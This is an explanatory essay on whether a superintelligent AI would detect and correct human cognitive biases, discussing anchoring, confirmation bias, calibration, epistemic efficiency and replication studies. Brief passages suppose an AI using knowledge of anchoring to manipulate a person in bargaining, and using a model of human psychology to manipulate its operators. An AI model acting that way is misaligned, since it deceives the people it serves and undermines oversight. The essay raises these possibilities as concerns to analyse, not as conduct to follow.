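# Whether advanced AI would see through human cognitive biases

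## Cognitive biases and the claim about advanced AI

A cognitive bias is a tendency of human judgment to depart from a stated standard of good reasoning in a predictable direction. Psychologists have documented such biases for more than sixty years, among both students and trained researchers. Several writers on artificial intelligence conclude from this work that a machine that reasoned far better than people would recognise the patterns in human error, allow for them, and form truer beliefs than people do. Whether they are right depends partly on psychology and partly on how much even a very intelligent observer can learn from watching people make decisions.

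Suppose a manager is running a late project to build a new booking system for a hospital. A salesperson promised it in twelve weeks before anybody had listed the work. In week ten the hospital asks for a firm date. The manager knows that twelve weeks is no longer possible, so she adds a little and says fourteen. To check the figure, she asks her team which parts are finished and gets a long list, but she doesn't ask which parts nobody has tried to connect yet. When one engineer reports that the transfer of patient records failed in a trial run, she asks him to repeat the trial, then to repeat it again with different data. When another engineer reports a successful demonstration, she thanks him and writes it down. A later date would mean losing a bonus and having an awkward meeting. The system goes live in week 22, eight weeks after the date she gave.

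Three biases affect that estimate. Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to stay close to a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. The manager's fourteen is close to twelve because she started from twelve. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, as when she asks only about the finished parts. Motivated reasoning leans towards the conclusion one would like to reach, as when she required two repeat trials before accepting one engineer's bad news but none before accepting the other's good news.

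An outside observer who knew nothing about software could notice a good deal of this. The promise of twelve weeks came before any list of the work, so it is almost no evidence of how long the work takes, yet the new estimate is very close to it. With the records of the manager's last twenty projects, the observer could also check whether her revised dates were usually too early, and by how much. If they were, the observer could add the usual shortfall to her next estimate and probably get a more accurate one. The records would not show why she gave early dates. She may have known they were early and thought that a tight deadline kept the team working.

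### Bias, noise, ignorance and differences of value

Calling a judgment biased requires a standard that it departs from, and the usual standards are mathematical. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, an essay written as groundwork for a discussion of machine superintelligence, treats a cognitive bias as a particular way of violating logic, probability theory or decision theory. Logic and probability theory describe how to reason in order to hold true beliefs, and decision theory describes how to choose actions that give the best chance of getting what one wants. Researchers dispute whether every commonly listed bias is really a mistake, but that dispute also requires a stated standard.

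Noise is scatter in judgments with no predictable direction. Suppose two managers, Anna and Ben, each estimate the length of five projects, all of which actually take 20 weeks.

| | Estimates (weeks) | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 14, 15, 15, 16, 15 | −5 | 25.4 |
| Ben | 13, 26, 16, 25, 20 | 0 | 25.2 |

Anna's and Ben's estimates have almost the same average squared error, 25.4 for Anna and 25.2 for Ben. This measure is the sum of the square of the average error (the bias) and the spread of the estimates around their own average (the noise). Anna's score is 25 of bias and 0.4 of noise, while Ben's is all noise. An observer who has spotted Anna's pattern can add five weeks to each of her estimates, which reduces her average squared error to 0.4. Ben's estimates can't be corrected this way, because his record doesn't show whether the next one will be high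 or low. The best an observer can do is average many of his guesses or look at the project itself.

Five projects is a small sample. If Anna's dates were as likely to be too early as too late, she would still give five early dates in a row about once in 32 times. A longer record with the same pattern would make luck a less likely explanation.

Ignorance also causes errors, but correcting them requires the missing facts rather than better habits of thought. If the hospital has changed the format of its records without telling anyone, the manager's date will be too early even if she reasons perfectly from what she knows. Ignorance can also be mistaken for bias, because if hospitals regularly make unannounced changes like this, her dates will be too early every time and her record will look just like Anna's.

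People can differ in their values without being wrong about the world. Some managers promise an early delivery date knowing they are likely to miss it, because they would rather deliver late than lose the client at the outset. An observer who reads that date as a forecast will mistake a preference for a bias. An overoptimistic manager could promise the same dates, so the observer needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

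### Three classic experiments

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations, and before each question they spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The group that saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25 per cent and the group that saw 65 gave a median of 45, although both had watched the number come from a spin of the wheel. Payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

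People can also anchor on a number they calculate themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. In five seconds the students could do only the first few multiplications, which give a larger result in the descending order, and they then adjusted upwards by far too little.

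Their account of this error applies directly to late projects. A project finishes on time only if every stage does, and the chance of success at a single stage is a natural starting point for guessing the chance for the whole. Seven independent stages that each have a 90 per cent chance of going well will all go well only 48 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman report a study by Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90 per cent red, or once from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the seven draws, the slightly worse bet. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that this tendency leads to unwarranted optimism about whether a plan will succeed or finish on time.

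The classic experiment on confirmation bias is older. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing each set. After each set, Wason told them whether it followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was that the three numbers increase.

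The rule is only that the numbers increase, but most people who see 2, 4, 6 guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. Suppose a student tests this guess with 8, 10, 12 and then with 20, 22, 24. Both sets get a yes, as will every other set that rises by two, because all of them are in increasing order. The student will never learn from such tests that the guess is wrong. To find the mistake, the student has to try a set that the guess rules out, such as 1, 5, 30, which also gets a yes.

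Only six of the 29 students gave the correct rule at their first announcement, while 22 gave a wrong one and one never announced a rule. The successful students had tried eight sets on average before their announcement, against fewer than four for the others. They had also written more sets that clashed with their stated reasons than sets that agreed with them (a mean ratio of 1.79, against 0.24 among those who were wrong). For 18 of the 22 who were wrong, the reason they had given for their first set was at least part of the rule they announced. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they wrote still fitted that rule in slightly more than half of cases.

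Wason's subjects had no reason to hope that the rule was "rising by two", but in a 1992 study the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a result to hope for. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the study, drawing on a newspaper article by Dan Gilbert. Ditto and Lopez told their subjects that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so both groups saw identical evidence. The subjects hoping for green stared at the strip much longer before they accepted the result.

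In another part of the work, the subjects judged a student's intelligence from information on cards that they turned over one at a time, most of it unflattering. They could stop whenever they reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going.

Kunda (1990) explains the general mechanism by distinguishing two kinds of goal. People who want to be accurate put more effort into a problem and choose the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate to it. People with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion, and they choose the beliefs and strategies most likely to get them there. Anchoring does not fit this pattern. Tversky and Kahneman stressed that the errors they found did not come from wishful thinking, and several appeared even when the experimenters rewarded correct answers. So a manager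 who stopped caring about her bonus might treat her two engineers alike and still say fourteen weeks.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them occur. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, somebody who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast does not help anyone tell which days will be wet.

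People generally give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate unknown quantities. Researchers have asked them for ranges that they are 98 per cent sure contain the true value, so the true value should fall outside 2 per cent of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside about 30 per cent of the time. They attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and do not adjust far enough in either direction.

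The error can change direction with the way the question is asked. Tversky and Kahneman used 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and asked one group for values that the true figure had a 10 per cent chance of falling beyond. The events this group had defined as 10 per cent likely happened 24 per cent of the time, so they were overconfident. A second group received the first group's median values and stated the odds directly. Events to which they gave an average probability of 34 per cent happened 26 per cent of the time, so they were too cautious. Correcting such judgments therefore requires knowing how the question was asked as well as who answered it.

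Tversky and Kahneman argue that people don't notice their biases because they never sort their experience in a way that would reveal them. A man could find out that only half of the things he had called 90 per cent likely came true, but he would need to tally his predictions by stated probability, and nobody does this naturally. A computer program with a log of his forecasts could do it instantly.

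### The claim

Much of the current interest in the subject comes from language models and reasoning models. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People type a question or request in ordinary words, and it produces a reply. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train it by rewarding correct final answers, which makes the kinds of steps that lead to them more common.

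The claim about advanced AI concerns a reasoner beyond these systems and far more capable than any person. Human judgment errs in predictable directions. Such a reasoner, with more ability and far more records than any psychologist, would find those directions, including some people have not noticed in themselves. It would correct for these biases when relying on what people told it and would itself be largely free of them, so its beliefs on most subjects would be truer than ours. The best-known form of the claim is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine intellect far beyond the human level would probably be more likely than people to be right on most topics. He derives a principle of epistemic deference from this. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* gives it as the rule that humanity should defer to such a machine whenever feasible.

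Whether advanced AI would see through human biases matters a great deal to people who hope it will improve decisions. An adviser that knew how far a manager's dates usually fall short could give the hospital a more accurate one, and it could help in the same way with estimates by doctors, judges and finance ministers. People may also be mistaken about morality and even about what they want, and Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence that saw past these confusions could help work out which aims it ought to serve. A more modest version of the issue has already arisen, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines when it is rational to defer to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts.

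Those who fear losing control of AI have as much reason to care whether the claim is true. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Greater insight into human error would not by itself make a machine benevolent. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, includes the premise that a system's cognitive abilities do not determine its final goals. A machine that understood anchoring could warn the manager to ignore the salesperson's twelve weeks. If it were bargaining with her over the date, it could also name the first number itself to anchor her.

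## What epistemic superiority means, and the argument built on it

A machine has epistemic superiority over people in some domain if it is better placed than they are to find out what is true there. A reasoner can be better placed in at least three ways, and it can have one of these advantages without the others.

One way to be epistemically superior to someone is to have more evidence. A hospital's project manager may be much cleverer than her deputy, but if the deputy took this morning's call about a change to the format of the patient records, the deputy can better predict when the booking system will be ready. Another way is to draw better conclusions from the same evidence. Two people can read the records of the same twenty projects, and only one may notice that the long delays all involved two suppliers. In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall named the two kinds of expert who have these advantages.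 A database expert deserves our trust because they have more information, and an analyst expert because they are better at judging what the information supports.

The third advantage is making fewer slips. The students whom Tversky and Kahneman asked for a product in five seconds had all the numbers in front of them and knew how to multiply. A pocket calculator, given the same numbers, gets 40,320 every time. Slips are worth separating from bad analysis because more time or a second attempt will usually fix a slip, but won't help someone who would draw the wrong conclusion however long they had.

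Biases can do damage in all three places. Confirmation bias leaves a person with one-sided evidence, and motivated reasoning distorts how they interpret it. Bias can also push slips in one direction, as it did with the students' low answers.

Philosophers who write about deference use "expert" broadly. *Deference Done Right* lists highly rational agents, objective chances (such as the chance that a fair coin lands heads), your own future opinions, and the probabilities that the evidence supports. Your future self is mostly a database expert, who will have read tomorrow's news but won't reason any better than you do. A highly rational stranger is an analyst expert, who may know fewer of the relevant facts than you do. An advanced AI could be both, to degrees that vary with the question. It might analyse the booking project far better than the manager does and still not know that her best engineer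 is about to resign.

### Superior to whom, and about what

Calling someone epistemically superior makes little sense without saying to whom and on what subject. A weather forecaster is better placed than a tourist to say whether it will rain in a valley this afternoon, but perhaps worse placed than a farmer who can see the cloud coming over the ridge.

A single piece of advice can also go beyond the adviser's expertise. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that expert opinions often include elements from outside the expert's domain, such as values. A surgeon may know better than anyone how often an operation restores movement to a knee. But when the surgeon adds that the patient ought to have it, the advice includes a view about how much pain is worth bearing for longer walks, which the patient is at least as well placed to judge. An AI adviser could mix facts and values in the same way,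 and its record of predicting surgical results would not be evidence that its value judgments were sound.

A designer might even deliberately make an AI much better in some domains than in others. Arbital, an online encyclopedia started in the 2010s, carried many articles on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose aims fit ours. Its article *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that would make an AI powerful enough to need special precautions. One is a realistic model of human psychology, which a system could use to manipulate its operators. The article uses the term "behaviorist AI" for a system with reduced ability to model human psychology. Such a system might know more than anyone about the interior of stars but be worse than a shop assistant at guessing why a customer chose the more expensive kettle, so it could be superior to us in astronomy without seeing through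 our biases.

Even when an AI is superior on average, the weaker party can still contribute. Suppose that an AI's estimates of project length have an average squared error of 9 and the manager's have one of 16, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. A blend that gives 64 per cent of the weight to the AI and 36 per cent to the manager has an average squared error of 5.76, lower than either's alone, because the manager's estimate contains information that the AI's leaves out.

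### Epistemic efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses a stricter notion that leaves no such room. He calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if its errors have no direction that you can predict. The definition in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* is "You cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates". For an agent A, in symbols:

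E[truth − A's estimate | what you know] = 0

E stands for an average over many cases, and the vertical bar means "given". Among all the cases that look the same to you, A's overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The average must come from actual results, so someone who feels sure that A guesses too low hasn't shown it until results repeatedly come in above A's estimates.

In an invented example, a planning office rules on building permits. Applicants, who have never seen its records, always guess that a permit takes 40 days. A consultant who has the records knows that the true average is 55 and always gives that figure. A clerk also knows that a quarter of the applications concern listed buildings, which the law protects for their historic interest. Permits for these average 70 days, and the others average 50. Four typical applications take 45, 50, 55 and, for a listed building, 70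 days.

| | Estimate (days) | Average shortfall (days) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 15 | 312.5 |
| Consultant | 55 | 0 | 87.5 |
| Clerk | 50, or 70 if listed | 0 | 12.5 |

The applicants are not efficient relative to the consultant, who can predict that their guesses will be 15 days too low and correct them by adding 15. The consultant's own guesses are still wrong for three of the four applications, by between 5 and 15 days. But the applicants can't predict whether those guesses will be too high or too low, so the consultant is efficient relative to them. The consultant is not efficient relative to the clerk. Although the consultant's errors average zero, the clerk knows that a guess of 55 days will be 15 days too low for a listed building and about 5 days too high for anything else.

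Once you have heard A's estimate, it is part of what you know. Suppose a forecaster exaggerates, saying 20 days for jobs that average 25 and 60 days for jobs that average 55. If the two sorts of job are equally common, the errors cancel overall, but anyone who has noticed the habit can add five days to the low forecasts and take five off the high ones. If the condition holds even after you have heard A's estimate, your own best estimate is A's. Any other estimate you could work out from what you know will have a larger average squared error, and the difference is exactly the average squared distance between the two estimates. In the table, the consultant's estimate is 5 days from the clerk's three times and 15 days away once, so the average squared distance is 75, which is the difference between the average squared errors of 87.5 and 12.5.

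An efficient agent can therefore be badly wrong. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence might not know the exact number, but it would be odd to expect it to overestimate the number by 10 per cent, because any reasoning that led us to expect this would also be available to the superintelligence, which could correct its estimate.

The closest everyday parallel to an efficient agent's estimates is the price of a heavily traded share. Share prices are often wrong, in the sense that they later jump. Suppose a company is waiting for a court ruling that has a one in four chance of raising its share price by £12 and a three in four chance of lowering it by £4. The average move is zero, so buying or selling beforehand makes no profit on average. If the average move were upwards, traders who saw this would buy, raising the price until the opportunity had gone.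 Arbital suggests treating somebody who claims to out-guess an efficient agent as an economist would treat an uncle who boasts of having known that General Motors shares were about to rise.

Markets also show how a test for efficiency can mislead. Some people make steady money by selling options with a simple strategy, and Arbital's advice is to suspect that the strategy will occasionally lose enough to wipe out the gains. Rare, large outcomes can also make a good estimate look biased. Suppose nine projects in ten take 20 weeks and the tenth takes 40. The average is 22 weeks, so a forecaster who always says 22 has no bias. Someone who watches five projects has a 59 per cent chance of seeing all five take 20 weeks, and will then conclude that the forecaster always says two weeks too many.

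Chess illustrates a related idea, instrumental efficiency, which concerns choices rather than beliefs. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of. An ordinary player should regard a chess program as efficient in this sense. If the program makes a move that looks silly, the player should conclude that it is about to do very well or that the move they had expected was worse than it seemed. Arbital did not extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think. The programs of the time were already far stronger than any human, but some of their moves that looked like mistakes really were mistakes. An agent can therefore beat every human player without being instrumentally efficient relative to all of them.

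### A proof that a superintelligence must be efficient

A commenter on Arbital's article offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two assumptions. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew of. And a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. Now imagine that a person can predict such an error. The superintelligence must then be able to predict it too, so it knows of a bias that it has left uncorrected, which contradicts the first assumption. (A slip in the comment's last line turns the conclusion round, so that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", but the steps lead the other way.)

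Being better at predicting errors does not mean being able to predict a particular one. Suppose 100 of the AI's estimates contain an error that somebody could foresee, and the AI finds 95 of them while a team of people finds 10. The AI is better at the task, but if two of the team's ten are among the five the AI missed, people have predicted errors that the AI did not. To rule this out, the commenter would have to assume that the AI can predict every error any human can, which is very nearly the conclusion.

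Probability theory provides a sounder version. Assume that A's estimate is the exact average of the truth given everything A knows, and that A knows everything you know. Then A's average error is zero in each of the situations that A can tell apart. What you know only sorts those situations into larger groups, and an average of zeros is zero:

E[truth − A's estimate | what you know] = E[ E[truth − A's estimate | what A knows] | what you know ] = 0

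Mathematicians call this the law of iterated expectations. The proof relies on a strong assumption, that the AI knows everything the person knows. The star example meets it because astronomers publish their evidence. The booking project doesn't, because if the manager knows that her engineer is leaving and the AI doesn't, she can predict that its date will be too early, however well it reasons. She can remove the error by telling the AI, but then its estimate is efficient because of what she told it.

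No real reasoner can meet the other requirement, an exact average, on a hard enough problem, because that would take unlimited computation. Researchers have tried to state a similar ideal for limited reasoners. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* concerns heuristic estimators, procedures that estimate the value of a mathematical expression from a set of arguments about it. In the natural formal version of its "principle of unpredictable errors", an estimator that uses the same arguments to estimate its own error should get zero. The update also reports important drawbacks in that version. The principle is about whether an estimator can predict its own errors, which ought to be an easier question than whether billions of other people could predict them.

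An AI might know of a bias and still not correct it, as can happen with mistakes in companies. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises just after it dismisses a chief executive or drops a policy that many traders had long thought foolish. The traders knew about the mistake but couldn't profit by correcting it, so it continued. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* concludes that the share prices of large companies are efficient but the companies themselves are not. An AI system could be in the company's position if it contained the information needed for an accurate answer but its training had rewarded a different one. Whether a given system corrects the biases it could detect depends on how its developers built it, and a definition of superintelligence can't settle that.

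### How much efficiency the claim needs

Another commenter on the same article objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. The commenter took the term to mean roughly "smarter in every way", whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. In the commenter's view, moving from "some" to "every" doesn't seem to change much about the economic value of AI or the problem of making it safe. The commenter also thought efficiency was sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them, and was willing to assume, as a first step, something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

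A reply in the same discussion argued that efficiency is very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, that it has understandable precedents in market prices and game-playing programs, and that it separates important superintelligences from much weaker things such as companies. The reply added that the idea quickly answers anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will believe something for a reason that a human can already see is bad. It conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but held that an AI efficient in no domain would not matter, since it could not even play superhuman chess.

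That last point conflicts with the article's own account of chess, in which programs beat every human but still made some moves that a human could correctly call mistakes. It holds only for efficiency relative to ordinary players. The objection's main point seems right, at least for human biases. The consultant in the planning office is not efficient relative to the clerk but still sees through the applicants' bias. The consultant only needs to know the direction and rough size of their error and to be free of it. A consultant who had found only ten of the fifteen missing days would estimate 50 days, and the average squared error would fall from 312.5 to 112.5, which is most of the possible improvement.

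Efficiency relative to all of humanity would still matter to someone who wanted to defer to an AI completely, because without it some human would have something to add.

### The argument in five premises

Without the assumption of efficiency, the case that advanced AI would see through human biases, and hold truer beliefs as a result, looks something like this:

1. Human errors are regular. In a given domain, people's judgments miss the truth in directions that can be predicted.
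2. A strong enough predictor can find those regularities in data.
3. It can tell them apart from differences in values and from private information, meaning facts that the decision-maker had and the predictor's data lack.
4. It does not share the errors.
5. Its advantage holds in the domains that matter.

If human errors were all noise, like Ben's estimates of project length, there would be no pattern for an AI to see through. But errors can follow a pattern without everyone always erring in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman's two groups erred in opposite directions depending on how the question was asked.

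Finding a regularity takes records of what people judged and what then happened, and smaller errors take more records to detect. In the planning office, the time a permit takes varies around its average with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of a little over 9 days. By a common rule of thumb, an average error stands out from chance when it is three times as large as its uncertainty. Detecting an average error of 15 days therefore takes four permits, while detecting one of a single day takes about 800. Greater intelligence could reduce that number, for instance by explaining some of the spread, as the clerk does with listed buildings, but it could not reach the same confidence if nobody had kept records.

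The premise about values and private information matters less for some uses. Someone who only wants to know when permits will arrive can add 15 days to every guess without asking why the guesses are low. The reason matters when circumstances change. If applicants say 40 days because they have misjudged the office, they will probably keep saying it after the office speeds up. If they say 40 days because their builders demand an early date before signing a contract, the gap may disappear once the builders stop asking. The reason also determines whether applicants would learn anything from being told about the gap.

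A machine could be free of human errors without being able to detect them. A calculator, for example, is immune to anchoring but can't detect it in people. A psychologist who lectures on anchoring can still overpay for a house because of the asking price, and a language model that learned from human writing might be more like the psychologist. A machine could also avoid our errors and still be less accurate than we are. One that always estimated 80 days would not share the applicants' optimism, but it would be off by 25 days on average, compared with 15 for the applicants. So the argument also requires the machine's own errors to be smaller than ours, which is part of what "advantage" has to mean in the last premise.

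That premise is hard to judge because the easiest domains to test are those with quick, clear outcomes. A planning office knows within months how long each permit took, but nobody finds out how a war would have gone if a minister had refused to start it. Contests between AI systems and superforecasters, people with a proven record among the most accurate human forecasters, provide evidence about events that can be checked. Applying the result to questions that can't be checked requires a further argument, perhaps that both kinds of question call for the same methods of reasoning.

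The five premises also depend on one another. Poor records would weaken the second, third and last together, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. The conclusion can also hold in some domains but not others. An AI could understand exactly how people misjudge building permits but have little evidence about how they misjudge marriages.

### What deference needs besides

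Even if all five premises are true, a person may have no good reason to believe what the AI tells them. To follow Bostrom's principle of deference, they must first recognise the right adviser. An applicant who hears "55" from the consultant and "35" from a man in the queue has to know which of them to believe. Goldman (2001) poses this problem for laypeople in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* A long record of correct dates would show the applicant whom to believe, even if they understood none of the consultant's reasons, much as people who can't follow a chess program's moves can tell from its wins that it plays well. Without such a record, an adviser who sees further than we do can look just like one who is mistaken, since both say things that we have no reason to believe.

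The adviser must also be honest. The law of iterated expectations supports the efficiency of the best estimate an agent could make, but other people hear only the estimate it announces. A consultant paid by the planning office to keep complaints down might know that permits take 55 days on average but tell everyone 70, so that their permits seem to come early. Applicants who compared notes would eventually notice the extra 15 days and subtract them. They would find it harder to correct for a consultant who padded the figure only for people unlikely to check.

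## Which human biases are errors

The argument that advanced AI would see through human biases starts from the premise that human errors are regular. Psychologists have recently rerun many of the experiments behind the textbook biases, and some results have held up much better than others. Researchers also disagree about whether people who show a bias are always reasoning badly.

### Which biases turn up reliably

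*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 published effects on 6,344 people in 36 separate samples. Ten appeared consistently, one appeared weakly and two did not appear. The table gives the sizes of four of the effects in d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. At a d of 0.2 the groups overlap almost completely, while at a d of 2 about 98 per cent of one group lies above the average of the other.

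| Effect | Original d | Replication d | Samples with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Describing a choice as lives saved or lives lost | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Going to a freezing match because the ticket cost money | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Becoming more conservative after seeing an American flag | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |

Anchoring was the most reliable effect that Klein and colleagues tested. Mount Everest is about 29,000 feet high. People who read that it is higher than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 feet on average, while people who read that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. The effect sizes (d) were larger than in the original study, but that study used a different design, so the difference doesn't show that anchoring has grown. Klein and colleagues also found that the size of an effect depended far more on the effect than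 on the sample, although most of their samples came from fairly rich Western societies. In *Many Labs 2*, a later project with 15,305 participants, 15 of 28 published findings replicated.

These anchors were true statements, so a sensible person might take them as hints. The evidence for anchoring is weaker when people know the number is irrelevant. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that business students offered more for goods if their social security numbers ended in higher digits. But when Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) and later Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) rolled dice in front of people to generate the anchors, they found no effect. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment is therefore a less secure example of anchoring than its fame suggests.

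Research on motivated reasoning has had a similar history. Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study of either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and asked whether the cream or the ban had made things better or worse. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of the others, so the cities with gun control did better. People often compare 223 with 107 instead and conclude that gun control increases crime.

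In Kahan's experiment, 59 per cent of people answered wrongly. Numerate people, who are good with numbers and inclined to use them, did better on the question about skin cream. On the question about guns, their advantage disappeared when the correct answer went against their politics, so the left and right disagreed most among the most numerate people. Many readers concluded that clever people use their skill to defend their own side.

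That conclusion has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans on five political topics, using a preregistered analysis. Numerate people were more accurate, by the same margin whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. But participants overall were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and controlling for their prior beliefs about the topic reduced this gap only to about 8 points. An observer who knew someone's party could therefore predict which way they would tend to misread the data, whatever their numerical ability.

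### Small biases in long chains of reasoning

A gap of nine points is modest, but it comes from a single judgment about a single table. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* is an essay by a researcher who worked on a US intelligence programme about bias in analysis from 2011 to 2014. It argues that small biases compound when a question takes long thought. A person forming a view on a complicated subject chooses how to frame it, picks out evidence, judges its quality and later remembers some of it. Bias can enter at each stage, and it usually favours the same side. The essay estimates that people rate evidence 8 to 16 per cent higher when it agrees with them, and cites a meta-analysis in which they chose such evidence almost twice as often as evidence against them.

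Each stage supplies the material for the next, so the author multiplies the effects. For a typical thinker the factors are 1.25 for framing, 1.9 for selecting evidence, 1.12 for judging it and 1.1 for remembering it, which multiply to about 2.9. The author adds a similar set for the influence of people the thinker trusts, which brings the total to 9, then reduces it to 6.6 because the biases don't always push the same way. A typical thinker whose evidence supports even odds would therefore give the favoured side odds of 6.6 to 1, or about 87 per cent. A very careful thinker would end up at 58 per cent.

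The author says these numbers are very rough and calls the one for framing a "pure wild guess". Multiplying them also assumes that reading twice as many friendly articles doubles the odds, but the real effect would depend on how convincing the articles were and whether readers took into account that they had chosen them. The figure of 87 per cent is therefore unreliable, though biases plausibly add up when they all favour the same side.

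The essay also argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence. It cites Kahneman and Klein (2009), who concluded that expert intuition becomes reliable only where the environment is regular, the expert has had enough practice, and feedback is quick and clear. The anchoring results fit this argument. Anchors had the most effect on estimates of the number of babies born in the United States each day, which few people know, and the least on estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York. If the essay is right, people are most biased on questions that events rarely settle, and an AI would also have the fewest outcomes to learn from on those questions.

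### The bias blind spot

People might be able to correct their biases if they noticed them, but they tend to see bias in others more than in themselves, which is called the bias blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, described various biases to 653 people and asked how strongly they and the average survey respondent showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated themselves 4.20 on average and the average respondent 4.73. The gap was similar in a second experiment with 404 people (4.36 against 4.84).

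People with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots in both experiments (a correlation of 0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation). To test whether these people were simply right about themselves, Mandel and colleagues also measured in the second experiment how biased participants actually were. The more able were somewhat less prone to anchoring and two other biases, but this did not explain their larger blind spots. Among earlier studies, West and colleagues (2012) found a similar link, while Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), using self-reported test scores, found none or a slightly negative one.

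An outside observer has no blind spot about somebody else's reasoning, which is a reason to expect it to judge that reasoning better than the person does. But Mandel and colleagues suspect that people rate others as more biased than themselves largely because of the survey itself. People read in the survey that a bias is common, so they may only be repeating this when they rate the average person as biased. In an earlier study by Pronin and colleagues, people saw about as much bias in one of their own parents as in themselves. An observer with records of a person's past judgments has a clearer advantage.

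### The case that many biases are sound

Some psychologists think their colleagues see bias where there is none. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gerd Gigerenzer calls this habit the "bias bias". For example, many people think a short run of coin flips is more likely to contain heads-heads-tails than three heads in a row. Textbooks treat this as a fallacy, because any particular sequence of three flips has a one in eight chance. But people who have learned this from watching many short runs are right, because four flips can come out in 16 equally likely ways, and heads-heads-tails appears in four of them while three heads in a row appears in only three.

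He also argues that researchers mistake noise for bias. People overestimate how many die of rare causes such as botulism and underestimate how many die of common ones such as diabetes. Noise alone could produce this pattern, which is often explained by dramatic deaths being easier to remember. If people's estimates vary as widely as the true numbers but match them only loosely, their estimates will be too high on average for the rarest causes and too low for the most common. Sorting the same data by people's estimates instead of the true numbers would reverse the pattern, because their highest estimates would be too high on average. An AI that had learned from textbooks that people underestimate common causes, and so raised their highest estimates, would make those estimates less accurate.

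Gigerenzer's argument has to be judged separately for each bias, and it does not explain all of them away. It works well for the coins, and partly for the choice between lives saved and lives lost, because a doctor who describes an operation by its survival rate may be hinting that it is a good idea. It doesn't explain the results of Stagnaro and colleagues, who asked people what a particular table showed and decided at random which answer would be correct, so a person's politics could not have been a clue to it. Gigerenzer adds that there is little evidence that the alleged biases harm people's health, wealth or happiness, but even if he is right, harmless errors can still be predictable.

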